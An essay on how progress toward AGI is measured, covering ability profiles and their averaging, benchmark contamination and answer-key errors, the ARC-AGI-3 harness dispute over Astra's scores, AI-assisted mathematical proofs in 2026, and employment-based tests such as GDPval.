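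*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out how DeepMind might build such a test, using ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. Evaluators would test a system on private tasks that an independent party had checked. They would give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the percentage of those people the system outperformed in each faculty.

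So far this is only a plan, and the paper's three profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Those may well be the faculties people most want to know about.

They describe a system that beats the human median in all ten faculties as likely to do well in many real-world settings. Few people would meet this standard, even though half of people are above the median in any one faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. The real share is higher because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but it would still be only one in eleven if every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5. A machine could therefore fail this standard while having no more weak spots than a typical adult.

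### Ten abilities at ten points each

One group, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, has published scores for real models. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, who have criticised the AI companies for quite different reasons, and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory behind the definition.

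That theory is called Cattell-Horn-Carroll, after three psychologists. For over a century, researchers have given people sets of mental tests and looked for groups of tests that the same people tend to do well on. The theory puts a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in one of McGrew's lists and explains that Hendrycks and colleagues left out the six physical or sensory ones. Hendrycks and colleagues turned the rest into ten abilities worth 10 points each, so a score of 100 would mean AGI.

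| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Problems that habit can't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
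| Memory storage | Keeping new information for later | 0 | 0 |
| Memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

A third of the 30-point rise came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked. On-the-spot reasoning and mathematics contributed another 13 points, and memory storage contributed none. To earn points for memory storage, a model would have to answer questions such as what it discussed with the user yesterday, or keep applying a correction without a reminder. Hendrycks and colleagues call the lack of this ability perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI, because a system that can't keep what it learns has to relearn its users' circumstances every time.

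The scoring involves some rough judgements. *A Definition of AGI* awards 2 points for science, and a model gets both if it is proficient in any two of physics, chemistry and biology, so it can get full marks without knowing any chemistry. The definition is also a list of tasks with sample questions, not a fixed exam. Anyone can grade a model with the best tests available, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that they never state whether a system need only perform well when prompted or must also act on its own.

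Nobody seems to have published a total score for Astra. Hendrycks and colleagues give totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website, and *A minimal dynamical model*, published in November 2026, still uses the 2025 scores. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues predicted that no system was likely to reach 100% within a year. They were probably right, but without a total score for Astra, nobody can say how close it came to 100%.

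### What an average hides

Suppose a system scores 90 out of 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is 81. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 because one of the scores is 0. A system that scores 81 on all ten abilities gets 81 by either method.

People who use the arithmetic mean assume that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, so that excellent mathematics offsets having no memory. Those who use the geometric mean assume that every ability is indispensable. That is also a value judgement, and a harsh one, since a deaf person might score 0 for auditory processing and therefore 0 overall, however strong her other abilities were. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to small changes near zero. If the system's tenth ability improved from 0 to 1, its geometric mean would jump from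 0 to 57, while its arithmetic mean would rise by a tenth of a point.

GPT-5 has this kind of profile. Its geometric mean is 0 because it scores 0 on memory storage. If a new version scored 3 out of 10 there and nothing else changed, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 60 and its geometric mean from 0 to 54. The same improvement could therefore be reported as very little progress or as a jump from nothing to about halfway to AGI, depending on which mean was used.

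Which rule is better depends partly on what you want to know. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new facts or events, but he still scored above average on IQ tests. A psychologist could reasonably say that he had kept his intelligence, while an employer could reasonably say that he was unable to do most jobs.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise that uses a whole family of averages:

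average = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p sets how far a strong ability can make up for a weak one. If p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and below 0 the weakest abilities matter even more. Fourati averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7 by this measure, and GPT-5 falls from 58 to 24. (His 58 is one point higher than the total Hendrycks and colleagues now give.)

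Fourati's reason is that abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, so the weakest part of a system limits the rest. This is plausible, but it doesn't determine which values of p to include. With his range, a system with nine perfect scores and one zero would get less than 40. He also has to replace zeros with a tiny positive number for the formula to work, so he reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5 when the true value is 0. He notes that his 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles. This is weak support, because the same percentage on two different tests needn't mean the same thing.

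The weights matter as much as the averaging rule. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory of human abilities as Hendrycks and colleagues but gives half of its generality score to sensorimotor ability. A system with no body could score at most 50%, even if it reasoned perfectly. Hendrycks and colleagues give movement and touch no weight, because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors and limbs. Both sides accept the research on human intelligence, so that research can't settle their disagreement.

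### Exams and their faults

Even if a profile lists the right abilities, the tests of those abilities can be misleading. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that companies sometimes "juice" their scores by training models on questions very similar to those in the test. This is one form of contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems of a certain kind, but has memorised the answers to 30 of the 100 questions in the exam. It will get those 30 right and about 42 of the other 70, so it will score about 72 instead of 60. Evaluators can detect some contamination by changing the names and numbers in the questions, since a model that understands a problem should still be able to solve it. Burnell and colleagues prefer to keep the questions private, which works better but prevents the public from checking their quality.

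Benchmark questions often contain errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, the set of hard mathematics problems on which o3 had impressed people in 2024. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Specialists had written them, which suggests how hard it is to write questions at the edge of what anyone can answer. A wrong answer key usually makes a model look worse than it is, while contamination can make it look better.

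Both problems appeared in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 bugs that models often failed to fix. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions, so a programmer who fixed every bug properly might have scored no more than 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the bugs in training. A model that remembered the original fix could pass a flawed test that a good new solution would fail. Gains above 84% might therefore reflect better memory rather than better programming.

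A test also stops being useful once models can solve nearly every problem on it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed, quotes a score of 97.6% for Astra on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest section. The corrected section has 43 problems, so Astra missed only one. The result is extraordinary, but the next model can improve on it by at most one problem, so nobody will be able to use the section to tell whether progress is speeding up.

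Astra's mathematics wouldn't raise its total on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, because GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics. They wanted to measure what a well-educated adult can do, and such an adult can't solve research problems. This limit is one of the better features of their definition, because without it a company could keep raising its model's total by improving its mathematics, even if the model still retained nothing between conversations. Most benchmarks that companies advertise don't limit how much one ability can contribute to the impression of general intelligence.

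AGI Society makes a related point about the proposed proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in fluid dynamics. OpenAI disclosed it within days of Brockman's and Jensen Huang's claims. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. A profile has to describe one system, because a company that took its mathematics score from one model and its speech score from another could report a general intelligence that it hasn't built.

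### Does a human profile fit a machine?

Even a clean test may not measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues' test of reading and writing includes finding the missing letter in "do_r". A child who can't do this almost certainly can't write an essay, but GPT-4 got full marks for writing and no points for letters. It received text as chunks of characters and had trouble identifying the letters inside them.

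Psychologists can assess people by testing a small sample of their abilities because human abilities are correlated. Someone with a perfect score in calculus can usually remember yesterday's conversation, so testers don't need to check. GPT-5 had a perfect score in mathematics but scored zero in memory storage. When a model's abilities are this uneven, evaluators can't assume that an ability they haven't tested resembles the ones they have. They need many more tests than they would for a person, and the model could still fail at something they didn't think to test.

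Some evidence suggests that machine abilities are correlated too. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which models' scores on various tests rose with the computing power used to train them. But this may only mean that spending more on training improves most abilities. It doesn't show that models' abilities divide up the way human abilities do, or that any one of them depends on the others.

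Quattrociocchi and colleagues use an older experiment to warn about interpreting good performance. In 1964 psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs that contained people from photographs that didn't, and the birds could then do it with pictures they had never seen. The pigeons could sort the photographs, but this doesn't show that they had anything like our concept of a person. Morris and colleagues would say that a test of AGI should measure the sorting, since they define AGI by what a system can do and not by how it does it. Under that definition, the pigeon example is an objection only if the unseen process makes the pigeon fail at a later task where a person would succeed, so evaluators should look for such tasks.

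The same disagreement affects the memory score. Many companies compensate for a model's poor memory by giving it a very long text to read before each answer, or by letting it search stored notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they fail on work that takes days or weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any tools built into it. Under that rule, a system that keeps good notes might score well on memory even if its underlying network learns nothing.

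People keep notes too, and we wouldn't say a doctor has no memory because she keeps files. But she also gets better at medicine by treating patients, and reading her old files wouldn't be enough for that. Burnell and colleagues admit that testing the whole system is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when you hand her a calculator, and that a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching if the system can use the internet. AGI Society lists Astra's 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, as a score "with tools", so we can't tell from it how much Astra knew without them.

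Burnell and colleagues also expect machines to have abilities that people lack. Some AI systems already perceive their surroundings with lasers, for example. A profile of human abilities leaves these out. This is a serious defect if the aim is to rank all possible minds, as Legg and Hutter wanted, but it matters much less if the aim is to find out whether a machine can do almost everything a person can.

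### What a public profile is good for

Hendrycks and colleagues say that their total can mislead. They note that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They recommend publishing the profile with the total. Morris and colleagues also want companies to describe a model's mixture of levels in its documentation.

A profile of abilities would improve the argument about AGI even if nobody agreed on a definition. Brockman's "70 to 80% there" could not be checked. GPT-5's 57% is no more precise as a measure of distance from AGI, since different weights would give a different number. But the table shows that the model scored zero on memory storage, and anyone can check the next model's score. People who dislike the equal weights can apply their own.

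The finer scores are even more useful. GPT-5 got 7 of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning, but none for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback on its guesses. The definition gives adaptation 1 point in 100. Joscha Bach, who thinks that learning a lot from a little is what present systems lack, would presumably give it far more weight.

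## Tests on unfamiliar problems

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The skills it already has don't count, because a company can produce those with training data.

We can assume that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because she must have used her general intelligence to learn the game. A chess program's engineers may have written the skill into it or given it millions of games to learn from, so we can't assume the same of the program. Chollet concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to learn many kinds of new task.

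His formal measure compares systems that reach the same level of skill. Much simplified, it is

intelligence = average over many tasks of [difficulty of the leap ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

where the leap is the distance between the task and anything the system has met before. Suppose two systems with the same prior knowledge learn a new card game equally well, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. The quick learner is far more intelligent by this measure. If someone gives the slow one another 20 million games, it may play better, but it won't be any more intelligent.

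A test of this kind must be new to the system's developers as well as to the system. In the 1960s a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles from intelligence tests, but its programmer knew what the puzzles were like and had worked out a general way to solve them. Chollet says that in such cases the developers are solving the test. He calls the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered "developer-aware generalization".

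*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, agrees that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. For example, a retired judge who struggles with new software may still give better advice than anyone around them.

### Coloured grids

Chollet's paper introduced a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background, and in the second, every black area that the lines enclose is yellow. Most people see the rule almost at once. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. Each has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't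 help with the next.

In the first public competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written steps. Making language models bigger hardly helped. Scores rose quickly only when models, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3, began to reason at length before answering.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 and kept the grids, but its puzzles combine several rules or require the solver to work out what a symbol stands for. People need about five minutes for each puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the earlier test. ARC Prize (2025), the non-profit that Chollet founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop to run the tests, reported that language models without reasoning scored 0% and the public reasoning systems scored in single digits. For each puzzle, at least two people had found the solution within two attempts.

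Companies then apparently trained their models on this kind of puzzle too. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize describes how a model can invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over. It believes that leading models have had such training, whether or not anyone intended it. When it gave Google's Gemini 3 some grids written as numbers, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the instructions had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This shows only that Gemini 3 knew the format, but a model that has trained on a million similar puzzles is no longer being tested on unfamiliar problems.

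### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they change only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

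ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. It made the private games harder and deliberately unlike the public ones, so that practising on the public games would help less.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each completed level,

level score = (actions in the human baseline ÷ actions the AI took)²

so an AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. (An AI can earn a little extra for beating the baseline.) Later levels count for more, because a player can sometimes finish the first by luck. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5.

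Suppose an AI matches the baseline on levels 1 and 3, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 4, and never finishes level 5. Its score for the game is

(1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 100% + 4 × 25% + 5 × 0%) ÷ 15 ≈ 37%

although it finished four of the five levels. The total score is the average over all the games. Only actions in the game count, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, so an AI may think for as long as it likes before each move. ARC Prize asked its human testers to stop after about 20 minutes.

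At the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. An AI that finished only the first level of every five-level game, at the human pace, would have scored 6.7%. These models were therefore failing most of the first levels, which serve as tutorials, or finishing them much less efficiently than humans.

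ARC Prize measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% in the summer and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on 24 July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September, reported that the new model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the provider adapter.

### Which score is Astra's?

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its models write out private reasoning before they reply. The standard harness discarded that reasoning after every move, leaving the model with only a record of its moves and whatever brief notes it had put in its replies. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

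The provider adapter keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets too long, the system summarises it, a process OpenAI calls compaction. With these two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize tested Astra both ways on 55 of the private games, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
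|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning effort. The adapter was also cheaper, because the model didn't have to work out the game again before every move.

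ARC Prize argues for the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and because a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. It also had good reason to distrust custom harnesses. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game. On a different game, the model scored 0% with or without it. A harness like that can contain a lot of human intelligence, and ARC Prize didn't want to give the model credit for it.

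But the adapter contains nothing about the games. OpenAI says it uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, and that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. The human testers also remembered what they had been thinking. Chollet's own standard is whether the developers gave the system knowledge of the task, and a memory that works the same way for tax returns as for puzzle games doesn't provide any. Memory alone can't account for the 99.9% either, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two settings in July and scored 38.3% on easier games. So 99.9% is the better estimate of what Astra can do as OpenAI's customers use it.

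The standard score is better for comparing models. TNW admits that its own launch coverage set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra's score on that harness was 62.7%, still a large improvement for one summer. Even the standard harness may not be equally fair to every company. According to The Decoder, part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features already available in Claude's. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score.

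Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that the draft announcement OpenAI sent to journalists gave a score of 98.6%, but the published page gave 99.9%. Two Stanford researchers blamed the shifting figures on "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test with small changes until the score looks its best. The two scores match the maximum-effort and high-effort runs in the table, so OpenAI probably did switch to the best of the six runs. The switch made little difference, because even the worst run scored 96.7%.

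### Which humans?

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim therefore means that some people can solve each game, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so people who gave up don't affect it. (*ARC-AGI-3* refers to the "upper-median best human", while the September post says the median.) OpenAI used the testers' gameplay logs to estimate what the average tester would have scored on the public games, counting failures, and got 48%.

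Both figures can be right. Suppose five of ten people finish a level. The median finisher sets the 100% mark, two finishers are slower and score less, and the five who don't finish score zero, so the average for all ten must be far below 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games was therefore well below a good player's score but about four-fifths of the average tester's. OpenAI had an interest in finding a low human average, but it used ARC Prize's own logs.

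The private games are harder for people too, so an average person would probably score less than 48% on them. If so, Astra beat the average person even with the standard harness. With the adapter, it also beat the stricter baseline, using fewer actions on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games, and it acknowledges that they didn't.

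People are still much cheaper than Astra. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they solved it. The score doesn't account for this difference, though it would matter to anyone deciding whether to use Astra.

### Why a full score isn't AGI

Chollet and his colleagues define AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. When they launched ARC-AGI-3, they said that a perfect score would not prove that a system met this definition, and they repeated this in September rather than agree with Greg Brockman. The games are small and closed. Unlike in a job, a friendship or a lawsuit, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a definite goal.

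The tests are better at showing that a system falls short of AGI than at showing that it has reached it. A person who can't learn a simple game in 20 minutes may just be tired, but a system that fails nearly all of the games clearly lacks something that people have. ARC Prize describes the series as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and AGI, and expects to need new tests as AI improves. Astra has closed the gap that ARC-AGI-3 measured, but that result doesn't show how many others remain.

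*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cautions that these tests may measure only skill at one class of abstract puzzle. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines results on ARC-AGI-3. People see a picture, whereas models usually receive a long list of numbers. If perception is the main obstacle, some early failures came from trouble reading the screen, and some later success came from reading it better. ARC Prize disagrees, because the Duke harness let a model win some games with the same list of numbers.

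A bigger uncertainty is what Astra learned before the test. Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge and experience, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the experience gained during the game. A model that had practised on a million invented games would have an advantage that testers could not subtract from its score. ARC Prize made the private games unusual to reduce this risk. It also found that Astra wrote itself precise notes about each game in its own shorthand, which looks more like working out rules than remembering them. Still, if Astra had become a much better learner in general, we would expect large gains on almost every kind of test. Live Science reports that it scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of many tests, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

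ARC Prize is considering how to test whether an AI system can improve itself, and whether it can innovate when nobody has set a goal. It doesn't seem to have announced a fourth version of the benchmark.

### Rediscovering general relativity

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of innovation with a known answer. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew up to about 1911, then see whether it comes up with general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

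A system couldn't pass this test by learning the answer from its training data, because nobody in 1911 could have written the answer down. The system could also check its work against Mercury's orbit, which astronomers already knew shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein became confident in his equations when they gave the right figure for this extra shift.

The test would be hard to run fairly. A single misdated textbook in the training data could reveal the theory, and so could a leading question. If a physicist asks the system whether gravity might be the curvature of space and time, she has done much of Einstein's work for it. If the system proposes 10,000 theories and a physicist who knows the answer picks out the right one, part of the discovery is hers. And if the system fails, that might be because the libraries of 1911 held much less text than a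 modern model trains on.

It is also an odd test of AGI in the usual sense. Almost everyone alive would fail it, so a system could fail it and still do nearly all the cognitive tasks a human can. A pass would be impressive, but it would cover only one problem in theoretical physics and wouldn't show whether the system could learn to run a shop.

### The mathematics of 2026

Researchers don't need an early cutoff if they give a system a problem that nobody has solved. AI systems solved several such problems in 2026, and three announcements got most of the attention.

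The first, in early September, concerned the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. It asks whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. The proof came from the unreleased OpenAI model already mentioned, but how much it relied on human work is disputed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a rival proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American (2026), "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." According to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, mathematicians in November thought the proof looked correct but had not finished checking it. By then Alpöge and Buckmaster had announced a stronger result.

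On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model. (Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* gives a different count, 706 significant results.) Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. So many results are good evidence of breadth within mathematics, which one lucky proof could not have shown. To judge how reliable the model is, though, we would need to know how many problems it tried, because solving 722 out of 1,000 would show far more reliability than solving 722 out of 100,000. We would also need to know who chose the problems, because picking one that is both interesting and solvable is a large part of a mathematician's work.

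On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. He published 17 million lines of code instead of an ordinary paper. The code is written in Lean, a programming language in which a small program can check every step of a proof.

The first news reports called the proof unverified, but within a day the maintainers of Lean's main mathematics library declared full confidence in it in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They made four checks. Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, rather than something subtly easier. Several proof checkers, written by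 different people in different programming languages, accepted every step. For the proof to be wrong, all of those checkers would have to contain bugs that let through the same mistake.

The Clay Institute still lists the problem as unsolved, according to IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo*. The institute's rules require publication and then two years of scrutiny, so the listing doesn't mean it doubts the proof. The mathematician James Maynard says that establishing a theorem isn't the same as explaining why it is true. Somebody still has to find the main ideas in those 17 million lines.

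Anyone with enough computing power can check the proof, but we have only the word of Alpöge, an insider, for how he and Claude divided the work. He says that he steered it towards a promising approach. He credits Claude with a specific choice in one of the constructions, and writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports. He also admits that he hasn't mastered all the mathematics in the proof, which supports his claim that Claude did much of it. His announcement didn't say which version of Claude he used, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. It came the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, and he acknowledged that people might view the timing cynically.

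### Depth or generality?

Few people expected the proof. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might arrive in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's problems by the end of the year. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP that he didn't think "any human was about to find this," but he may have been wrong. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford said that Alessandro Maria Masullo had a 900-page draft proof, written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it.

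Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, called the Riemann Hypothesis the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". People once thought of chess in much the same way, and Chollet's argument about chess programs applies here too. A human who proved the hypothesis would certainly have general intelligence, but we can't infer the same of a machine that proved it.

Mathematics also suits current systems unusually well. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and if their answers can be marked as exactly right or wrong. The proof checker Lean can mark proofs this way, millions of times a day if necessary. Understanding AI suggests that AI may be able to solve the hardest mathematical problems but still struggle to plan a wedding, a task whose results no program can mark in this way.

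However, research is less narrow than chess. The rules of chess never change, whereas a mathematician facing an old problem may have to invent new methods. Tao said in March that people prize the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing kinds. Alpöge's proof will be evidence of the ability Chollet wants to measure if it contains either of these, and weaker evidence if it is an enormous combination of known techniques. The proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet which it is.

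A smaller result from August may be more revealing. Anthropic had asked Claude to work on the Riemann Hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a long-standing related result, an improvement Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product of the request. Two Anthropic mathematicians checked the work. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that this was further evidence that AI can do interesting research, "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it."

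The year's most impressive results also came from different systems. Astra won the games, an unreleased OpenAI model wrote the Navier–Stokes proof and the October manuscripts, and some version of Claude worked on the Riemann Hypothesis with guidance from a professional mathematician. Anthropic could quite cheaply learn something about how general that version of Claude is by giving it the private ARC-AGI-3 games, and then a job that it has never done and that no program can grade.

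## Tests by work done

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, who had worked on AI since the 1960s, proposed replacing Turing's test with an employment test, which would judge machines by the jobs they can do. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his rule that AI programs must be able to do "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Until they can, researchers would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably. His examples included meeting planner, cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and roofer's helper.

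Jobs test learning and sustained work, which a conversation leaves out. Testing machines on jobs also fits OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI by economically valuable work. But "the fraction of jobs" could mean the share of occupations, workers or wages. If machines can do 50 of a country's 500 occupations, that is 10% of occupations. If the 50 include drivers and cashiers, they might employ 30% of workers, but if those jobs pay badly, they might account for only 20% of wages. To pass in full, a machine would also have to do every job, which is far more than any one person could manage.

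### Must the machine make coffee?

Two other well-known tests require a body. MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, explains that a robot passes the coffee test by making coffee in an unfamiliar house. It must find the machine, work out the buttons and look for the coffee in the cabinets. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak inspired the test in 2007 by predicting that nobody would ever build such a robot. Ben Goertzel's robot student test, from 2012, requires a robot to enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree. The coffee test is quick and hard to rehearse for, but a robot could pass it and be useless at everything else. The robot student test covers much more but takes years.

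A robot may fail to make coffee because of its hands rather than its intelligence. Testers could check by having a person operate the same robot remotely, seeing only what its cameras show. If the person can make the coffee and the AI can't, the hardware isn't the problem. With a control like this, physical work could count even for people who define AGI by cognitive tasks, because a lot of physical work involves thinking, such as when a cleaner has to decide which papers on the floor are rubbish and which are somebody's homework.

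AI models are getting better at controlling robots. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) claims "substantial progress on robotics evaluations". Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's account of robots that solved a puzzle cube, unscrewed a bottle cap and drew a picture under Fable 5.2's control. On a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, the model also outperformed most AI systems built specifically to control robots. However, Anthropic chose which tasks to film, and unscrewing a bottle cap is much easier than working in a stranger's kitchen.

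The main benchmarks of paid work test only work done on a computer. Even a perfect score on all of them would not show whether a system could do the work of a cleaner or a roofer's helper, two of the jobs on Nilsson's list.

### Blind comparison with professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's benchmark of paid work, named after gross domestic product. It covers 44 occupations with high total wages that people do mostly on a computer, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned real pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, usually some files to work from, and a finished product such as a slide deck, spreadsheet or design drawing. A typical task takes an experienced person about seven hours.

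On 220 of these tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared unlabelled work by the human and a model. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the human in 47.6% of comparisons. This figure includes ties, so a model that won as often as it lost would score above 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore further from parity than 47.6% suggests.

The blinding was imperfect because graders could sometimes recognise a model by its style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two graders agreed only 71% of the time. The win rate also doesn't show how serious the mistakes were. GPT-5 lost mainly because of bad formatting, which a client can often fix quickly, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost mostly because they hadn't followed the instructions, which can make a report useless.

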